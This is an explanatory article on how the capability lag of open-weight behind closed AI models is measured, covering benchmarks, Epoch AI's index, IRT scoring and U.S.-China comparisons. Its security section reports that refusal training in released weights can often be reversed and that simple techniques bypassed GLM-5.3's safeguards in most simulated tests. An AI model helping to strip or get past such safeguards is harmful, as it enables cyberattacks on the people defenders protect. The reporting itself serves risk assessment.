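# Pitfalls in measuring the capability gap between open-weight and closed AI models

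## Open-weight and closed models, and how far apart they are said to be

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it through the developer's service or not at all. The most capable models have so far been closed. Government institutes, research groups and individual researchers estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, usually in months. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

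Estimates of the gap can differ by nearly that much for a single model. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, along with its scores on standard tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that those scores made V4 Pro about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had released roughly two months earlier. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, estimated from reasoning tests that the model trailed the frontier, the most capable models of the day, by some 3 to 6 months.

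### The two kinds of model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. Licences also differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a database that separates weights with no restrictions on use (Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) from weights with some restrictions (Google DeepMind's Gemma 4) and weights for non-commercial use only. Developers sell access to most closed models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. A few closed models have no outside users.

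A company can offer both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI sells access to its flagship models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of a smaller one, gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service.

The early leading open-weight models were American and far behind the closed ones. On a composite of four tests from that period, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, a score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Today most of the leading open-weight models come from the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes the GLM series. The lead among them changes hands every few months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight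 model at its release in June. By December 3, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives it 337 points on an index that combines many tests, against 368 for the closed leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on December 1, is the leading American open-weight model on that index, with 323 points. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of nine public tests, but Ergo beats Kimi on all three tests that Amazon built and kept out of training. Moonshot may have tuned Kimi to the public tests, or Ergo may be better at the kind of work Amazon tests. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and nearly every comparison of open-weight and closed models has the same problem.

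### Benchmarks, agents and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so evaluators can test different models on the same tasks. Some benchmarks consist of questions, such as GPQA Diamond, which has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Others consist of practical tasks. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model receives a real software project and a description of a fault, and the score depends on whether the repaired code passes its tests. In PortBench, which CAISI built and does not publish, the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

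The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, on GPQA Diamond and PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond and 42% on PortBench, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 93% and 80%.

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To repair or rewrite a program, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and passes back the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the model finishes or exhausts its budget. A model that works this way is called an agent. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's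 AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed a model attacking a simulated company network up to 100 million tokens per run.

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness and the budget, so two evaluators can get different results from the same model on the same benchmark. CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other people's, and suspects that its instructions to the model, its harness and its token limits are the cause. An evaluator comparing two models has to decide whether to give both the same set-up or to give each the set-up that suits it best. The choice can change the measured gap.

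### Why people want the number

The most urgent reason is security. If a closed model turns out to help criminals, its developer can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, ban accounts, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy the weights, share them and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors. The published model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training.

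Defenders need to know how long they have between when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability and when people can download that capability without the developer's safeguards. AISI calls this interval a "preparation time". In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, by its account the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish unaided, and gave access only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could also build such tools by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

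The team works at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so its warning about an open-weight rival also serves Anthropic's interests. But the team's view of GLM-5.3's ability has outside support. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index of cybersecurity tests, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the model too.

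Buyers also want to know the size of the gap, because open-weight models have practical advantages. AISI notes that buyers can host them privately, adapt them to a task, pay only for computing, and build on a model that the provider cannot later change or discontinue. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company may well accept a lag of a few months at a seventieth of the price, if that lag holds for its own work. But on the simulated network, V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it came out.

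Since the leading closed models are mostly American and the leading open-weight ones mostly Chinese, commentators also use the gap between them to measure the race between the two countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats V4's lag as a sign that Chinese firms are not closing in, in line with estimates of an American lead of roughly seven months. CAISI's eight-month estimate itself compares American with Chinese models. The open-closed gap and the U.S.-China gap are closely related, but they can differ. Some Chinese models are closed, and on Raschka's measure the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

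### The published estimates

*How far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, has the widest spread between estimates within a single study. It gives one figure for public benchmarks and another for private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. The table lists it alongside the year's other main estimates.

| Source | Month (2026) | Kind of test | Open-weight models' lag |
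|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Epoch AI | May | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to many benchmarks | 4 months on average since January |
| *How far behind are open models* | May | Nine public and eight private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI | July | Cyberattack tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
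| Barry | October | Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score | About 3 months (93 days) |

The rows describe different models at different dates, so the column does not show a trend, and the table is not evidence that the gap shrank from eight months in May to three in December. The CAISI and Raschka rows are also based on different test suites and different definitions of "behind".

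Estimates from a single organisation also vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes an average lag of about three months in an October 2025 estimate, four months in May 2026, and about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI's figure differed between models. In July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level on cybersecurity with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. As with DeepSeek, the developer's account implied a much shorter lag than the government's tests did.

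### Which way the errors run

Most of the known faults make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. If a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data (contamination), the model's score rises without a matching rise in skill. Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark has a milder form of the same effect, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason why its four-month estimate may be too low. Saturated tests, on which the best models all score near the ceiling, hide any remaining gap, as GPQA Diamond did between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. Short tests don't measure how well models handle long tasks. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 78 to Claude Fable 5.2's 75 on the public coding test DeepSWE, but 13 to 73 on Amazon's set of very long tasks.

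Unreleased models skew estimates in the same direction, because most estimates can count only publicly available models. *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that American companies take months to release their models and that Chinese laboratories use those months to raise their own benchmark scores.

Some faults make the gap look too large. The owners of private benchmarks often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a subtle fault in the host's installation lowers the score. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underrates open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early high score. Contamination can also widen the apparent gap. *How far behind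 are open models* names two private benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, where closed models' scores may be too high because their developers may have had some exposure to the questions.

Other measurement choices can widen or narrow the reported gap. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six under a stricter rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days a month later, though the model had not changed. The mix of tests also matters. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyberattack tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. Harnesses and token budgets can favour either side, depending on which models they suit.

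## What "months behind" means

On April 30, 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points in Epoch AI's May data. The highest-scoring closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.35. There are at least three ways to measure the gap between them.

The score gap is the difference between the two scores on one date, here 7.75 points. The backward-looking gap is the time since closed models first reached the level that the best open-weight model has today. The first closed model to pass 151.6 points was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, so on April 30 the backward-looking gap was 163 days, a little over five months. The forward-looking gap is the time that open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier, here GPT-5.5 Pro. Nobody could measure this in April, because open-weight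 models had not yet reached that level. They still had not in the data that Epoch AI used on September 1, where the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, had 157.3 points and GPT-5.5 Pro, rescored since the spring, had 161.7. The forward-looking gap was then known only to be more than four months.

A new leading closed model changes the score gap immediately, but it affects the backward-looking gap only later, when open-weight models approach its level. Until April 22, the closed leader was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.73 points, and the score gap was 6.1 points. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the next day, the score gap rose to 7.75 points. The backward-looking gap grew by one day, as it would have if OpenAI had released nothing. The backward-looking gap can therefore be short even when closed models have just pulled further ahead.

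OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 surpassed its scores on several benchmarks on January 20, 2025, about 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models* explains that, in hindsight, this interval is both the forward-looking gap for September 2024 and the backward-looking gap for January 2025. For the newest closed models, only the start of the interval is known, because no open model has matched them yet.

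Suppose the score gap is G points, the closed frontier rises by r points a year and the open-weight frontier rises by s points a year, both in straight lines. The closed frontier was at today's open-weight level G/r years ago, and open-weight models will reach today's closed level in G/s years, so the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if r and s are equal. With a score gap of 8 points and a closed frontier rising by 14 points a year, the backward-looking gap is about 7 months. The forward-looking gap is 9.6 months if open-weight models gain 10 points a year, and 4.8 months if they gain 20. Using a backward-looking figure as a forecast therefore assumes that open-weight models will improve exactly as fast as closed ones have.

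### How Epoch AI gets four months

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is a backward-looking gap. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available and finds the most recent date on which the model leading the index was not significantly better. The day's lag is the number of days since that date, and the estimate is the average of the daily lags.

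An ECI score depends on which benchmark results exist for a model, so Epoch AI needs a test for whether one model is "significantly better" than another. It draws a new set of results at random from the full set, with some results repeated and others left out, and refits the whole index. It does this many times, comparing the open-weight model with the old leader within each refitted index. A draw heavy in easy or unusual tests may move both scores together, and comparing the models within the same draw cancels out that shared movement. If the open-weight model beats the old leader in at least 5% of the draws, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

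This rule gives the four-month lag. The strict rule requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the old leader's, and it gives a lag of six months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since a model counts as having "caught up" with an old leader even if it loses to it in 95 draws out of 100. The rule also makes the gap look too small when a model has been tested less, because the model's score varies more from draw to draw and the old leader is less likely to be clearly ahead. In the May data, Kimi K2.6's interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, and its upper end almost reached GPT-5.5 Pro's central score.

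On April 30, the choice between the strict rule and the 5% rule could change the lag by weeks or months. Under the strict rule, the lag was 163 days, counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release. If the 5% rule treats Gemini 3 Pro as within reach, the count starts on December 11, when GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it, and the lag is 140 days. If GPT-5.2 Pro is also within reach, the count starts on February 5 and the lag is 84 days.

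Epoch AI had made an earlier estimate in October 2025 with a different method. It plotted the closed and open-weight frontiers since January 2023 as two lines on a chart of score against date, then averaged the horizontal distance between them across score levels. The average gap was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). In May, Epoch AI described the new gap as slightly larger, but this is weak evidence of widening because the old interval already includes four months and the two methods can give very different answers for the same model.

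The October method measured the lag from the first day a closed model reached the open model's level, while the May 2026 rule measures it from the last day the open model would have matched the frontier. By the October method, DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, because their scores of 125 and 126 were equal within the noise. Under the May 2026 rule, its lag would be about ten weeks at most, because GPT-4 was still the top scorer on February 28, 2024, the day before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus edged past it. The two results differ by almost a year because the frontier hardly moved for that long after GPT-4.

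### Turning points into months

The score gap avoids these dating problems, but a gap of 8 ECI points means little by itself. Epoch AI compares it to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's scale is easier to interpret because every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about twelve times higher, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

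Dividing a score gap by the rate at which the frontier score rises converts it to months. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a gap of eight points is about seven months, and the ends of its interval, 7 and 11 points, are six months and a little over nine.

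The same data from the first five months of 2026 therefore support a gap of four, six or seven months, and each figure is valid under its own definition. Four months is the time since the best closed model's score was last statistically indistinguishable from that of the best open-weight model. Six months is the time since the best closed score was last below the open-weight model's central score. Seven months is the time closed models need, at their usual rate of improvement, to gain the number of points that separates the two.

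The difference between six and seven months comes largely from closed models being released at intervals rather than continuously. On April 30, Kimi K2.6 scored between two former closed leaders, GPT-5 Pro, which was 205 days old, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was 163 days old. The strict rule counts from the higher-scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, and gives a lag of 5.4 months. Counting from GPT-5 Pro would give 6.7 months. Dividing that day's score gap by the trend's monthly gain gives 6.6 months.

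At 14 ECI points a year, one point equals about 26 days of frontier progress. The 90% interval for Kimi K3 in Epoch AI's September data runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Those five points equal more than four months of progress, so an estimate with decimals can look more precise than it is.

The number of months that one ECI point represents has also changed. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so one point equaled about two months. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind GPT-4 by the October method, but only about 3 points behind the leading closed model when it came out. The four-month lag of early 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 points. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and added that this was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". A chart of the lag in months alone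 would not show the larger gap in points.

### Release day and the days after

A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Raschka's chart shows this. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open model's weights became public. The testing company Artificial Analysis keeps the index's scale constant so that models from different years are comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and had grown to 93 days by December 3.

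The lag grows steadily until a new open-weight leader appears, then drops, so a release-day measurement records it at a low point. Raschka's other release-day lags are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. All of these figures understate the lag on an ordinary day. If a new open-weight leader arrives every two or three months, the average lag is about a month longer than the release-day lag. Epoch AI's four-month figure is a daily average that includes the time between releases, which is one reason it isn't comparable to Raschka's 64 days.

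The lag also depends on which day counts as the release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Counted from October 23, its lag was 52 days. Kimi K3 had followed the same pattern, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 for the release and July 27 as the latest date for the weights. Until the weights are out, such a model is closed in practice, since Moonshot can still monitor and refuse its users. The later date is therefore the right one for questions of misuse. The earlier date is better for judging the skill of Moonshot's engineers, though even that comes after the day they finished training. Release dates for closed models are ambiguous in the same way.

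### The model above, the model below, or a line through them all

Because models are released one at a time, an open-weight model almost never has exactly the same score as a closed one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to estimate the lag. Comparing the open-weight model with the closed model scoring just above it gives too short a lag, because the open-weight model has not quite reached that score. Comparing it with the closed model scoring just below it gives too long a lag, because the open-weight model has already passed that score. The third way is to fit smooth curves to both frontiers and measure the distance between the curves.

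An open model's lag can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured from the closed model ranked just above it or the one just below. On ECI, DeepSeek-R1 falls between OpenAI's o1-mini, dated September 12, 2024, and o1, dated December 17. Its lag at release was 34 days measured from o1 and 130 days measured from o1-mini.

scaling01 prefers the curves, which treat both sides alike and also show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But they depend on the kind of curve one chooses, and they smooth over any real break in the trend. If Kimi K3 really was a sudden leap, a line through its weaker predecessors would hide part of it. The essay therefore reports the interval between the two neighbours as well as the trend, and does so on two indexes: ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that weighs everyday agent and coding work heavily.

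| Kimi K3's lag, by scaling01's calculation | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest closed model above | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Nearest closed model below | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fitted trend curves | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward-looking, to Claude Mythos Preview's level | not calculated | 8.6 months (Moonshot's own trend) |

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag on its launch date range from 1.2 to 8.6 months. The choice of index accounts for the largest part of this spread. Kimi K3 ranked just below the 37-day-old Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index, but among models from February and March on ECI. How an index combines its tests affects the estimate more than how the days are counted. Within either index, the trend curves give a longer lag than both neighbouring models do, because Kimi K3 scored above the trend set by its Chinese predecessors.

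The ECI column uses a preliminary score of 155.5, which scaling01 computed from the few results available in the first days. By September, Epoch AI had the model at 157.3. Both scores fall between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the interval of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not change. A lag measured against Epoch AI's trend line is more sensitive to the revision. On that line, 155.5 points corresponds to late December 2025 and 157.3 to about February 10, 2026, so the lag would fall from 6.7 months to 5.1.

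The 8.6 months in the last row is a forward-looking gap. The essay estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, would score about 161 on ECI, and extends Moonshot's trend to the date when it reaches that score, December 23, 2026. The gap is the time between those two dates, with a 90% interval of 7 to 10.6 months. The same method gives 8.8 months for Z.ai's trend (6.6 to 12.5) and 11 months for the trend of all leading Chinese models together (8.7 to 14.4). Mythos Preview doesn't affect the backward-looking rows, because Kimi K3 scored far below it.

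A forecast of this kind depends heavily on the index. In the longer extrapolations, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI.

Kimi K3.1 Pro already provides a partial check on the forecast. It scored higher on the Progress Index than every closed model before Fable 5.1, including Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a slightly weaker relative of Mythos Preview. Its weights were out seven weeks before December 23. That suggests the forecast was somewhat too long, though Artificial Analysis' index had consistently shown shorter lags than ECI, and a result on one scale can't settle a forecast made on another. Willison noted that when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' current rating, above Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. When only one closed model is ahead, the backward-looking gap by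 the model above is that model's age, however large its lead.

*How far behind are open models* measures the gap on each benchmark separately, without a composite score. It sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and records the time between a closed model first crossing each one and an open-weight model doing the same. It dates each gap by the open-weight model's release. The study excludes thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed yet. This keeps recent estimates comparable with old ones, since the study could not have counted unfinished gaps in the past either.

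The resulting figure measures how long gaps last before an open-weight model closes them, which is not quite the distance between the best open-weight model and the frontier. It tends to be longer than a count from the closest closed model, because one release can cross several thresholds, some of which closed models passed long before. When a reader of the study asked how Kimi K2.5 could appear with a ten-month gap on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, the reply was that the model was less than ten months behind but had closed a gap that had lasted ten months. The study measures gaps this way on both public and private benchmarks, so the method can't explain the difference between the two estimates.

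The study is also subject to a winner's curse: scores vary from run to run, so the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky run and makes the measured gap too large. The study acknowledges this bias but does not correct for it. Missing results are a separate problem, because an untested model may have been able to cross a threshold before the first one on the leaderboard did. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have crossed it earlier and changed the gap, and rejected the data point if so. The human researchers sometimes overruled it, always to restore a rejected data point.

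### Open against closed, and China against the United States

CAISI's eight-month gap is the distance between two trend lines on a chart, one fitted to the most capable publicly released American models and the other to the Chinese ones. The calculation includes DeepSeek V4 Pro as the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, and whether DeepSeek published the weights doesn't affect the result. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 has the same kind of chart. It compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 as the model nearest to it in capability. scaling01's essay also compares the two countries, and its Chinese trend lines are not limited to open-weight models.

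In 2026 the U.S.-China gap has mostly been close to the open-closed gap, because the best Chinese model has usually been open-weight and the best open-weight model has usually been Chinese. Neither pattern has to hold. The best Chinese model was closed for a while after March 31, when Alibaba launched Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. It scored 149.1 on ECI in Epoch AI's May data, against 148.2 for Kimi K2.5, then the best open-weight model. The difference was under a point, or less than a month at the frontier's rate of improvement, but it could be much larger if a Chinese laboratory kept its strongest model closed. The open-closed gap would then widen while the U.S.-China gap stayed the same.

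Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, it matched the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the open-closed gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Both Llama and Claude are American models. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models. The results were nearly the same from Llama 3.1 onwards, but before that the Chinese-only gap was notably larger.

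Llama 3.1 also shows that a small difference in scores can change a model's measured lag. Raschka puts the model 71 days behind, counting from GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Epoch AI's central scores from October 2025 agree with that starting point, with GPT-4o at 128.4 and Llama at 128.1, although Epoch AI treated differences of that size as noise. In the September 2026 version of the index, Llama leads GPT-4o by 0.2 points, so a strict count would start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and give a lag of 33 days.

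The American open-weight models of 2026 have lagged further. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier on its release day, and the closed models ahead of it were also American. Ergo's lag is the relevant one for a policymaker asking what American companies can run on their own machines without relying on a Chinese model. For the question of what a criminal can download, the relevant lag is Kimi K3.1 Pro's, because a criminal does not care where the weights come from.

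## How many tests become one score

CAISI's score of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Epoch AI's score of 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 each combine results from many tests. Models rarely take the same tests, so a plain average of percentages would rank a model tested only on easy tests above a stronger model tested only on hard ones. Examiners face the same problem when students sit different papers, and a standard solution is Item Response Theory (IRT). IRT estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on who solved which questions.

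### Ability and difficulty on one scale

CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the question is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 95% if it is three units higher.

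The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a question are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same question, the difficulty δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, leaving only the difference between their abilities. The ratio is therefore the same on every question, so a single number can describe the gap between two models.

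Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand. A computer searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and models that took several tests link the others together. Suppose model C solved 95% of an old test (odds of 19 to 1) and 40% of a new one (odds of 0.67 to 1). Model A took only the old test and solved 80% (odds of 4 to 1). C's odds are 4.75 times A's, so on the new test A's odds should be 0.67 divided by 4.75, or 0.14, which is a score of about 12%. A now has a predicted result on a test it never took. (The example treats the questions within each test as equally hard.)

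Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so each publisher picks its own scale. CAISI sets its scale so that a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

### What 460 points mean

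GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points (1,260 to 800). Every 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. CAISI's May report rounded the scale to a tripling of the odds every 200 points (the exact factor is 3.16), so the same lead also appears as a factor of about 12.

With either factor, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. With the factor of 14, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. CAISI's margin of error for each model is ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true factor could be from about 11 to 18.

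The 93% applies to single tasks, and the gap in a benchmark's average score is usually much smaller. If the weaker model solves three tasks 1%, 50% and 99% of the time, it averages 50%. A model with 14 times the odds on each task solves them about 12%, 93% and 99.9% of the time. It averages 69% because it still fails most attempts at the hardest task and has almost no room to improve on the easiest. V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the ratio of their odds there is only 4.4.

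### A slope for each benchmark

Epoch AI adds a third quantity, a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

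The same lead in ECI points can therefore mean different odds on different benchmarks. The average open-closed gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and a model that far above the common difficulty has an expected score of 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI. CAISI's version has no slopes, which amounts to assuming that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier benchmarks less influence on the result. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, points out that the choice of benchmarks still acts as a weighting. The method uses each model's average score on a benchmark, not its answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence.

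### One ability, chosen tests and missing results

All of these fits assume that one ability explains a model's results on every test. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their fit still worked fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors had a pattern. On the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension besides general capability. Its author called this dimension "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding and weakness at vision and mathematics.

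If open-weight models have different strengths from closed ones, their measured lag will depend on how the index weights different skills. Kimi K3 seems to be an example. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch results, of which 24 tested vision or agent work and none tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. But it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that was not among the 35.

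Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. A general index could therefore miss an open-weight model that is unusually good at cyberattacks but ordinary at everything else. CAISI avoids this by fitting a separate scale for cybersecurity. A LessWrong post, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, gives each model four abilities instead of one, so the single gap between open-weight and closed models becomes four.

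The tests must also represent the ability the score is meant to measure. Ho and colleagues think their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If open-weight developers concentrate on coding agents, a set like that will overstate the gap in coding, and a set made up mostly of coding tasks will understate the gap in mathematics.

The original fit covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores existed. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Missing scores do little harm if they are random, but developers choose which results to publish, and outside testers do not run every model on every test.

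An overall score can shift when actual results replace estimated ones, as happened in Kimi K3's first days. scaling01 first converted Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score into an ECI of 158.3. Actual results, including a weak one on FrontierMath, lowered the estimate to 155.5, a drop equal to about ten weeks of frontier progress. In cybersecurity, UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall score from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and reported a wider margin of error than for other models. That margin accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at writing exploits, which the benchmark tests, than at other kinds of attack.

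### Who chooses the weights

CAISI's May fit weighted five fields equally, and each benchmark equally within its field, so abstract reasoning counted for as much as all of cybersecurity. The fifteen benchmarks in the July assessment of GLM-5.2 covered cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. They no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. CAISI's estimated gaps of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2 therefore come from different mixes of tests as well as different models.

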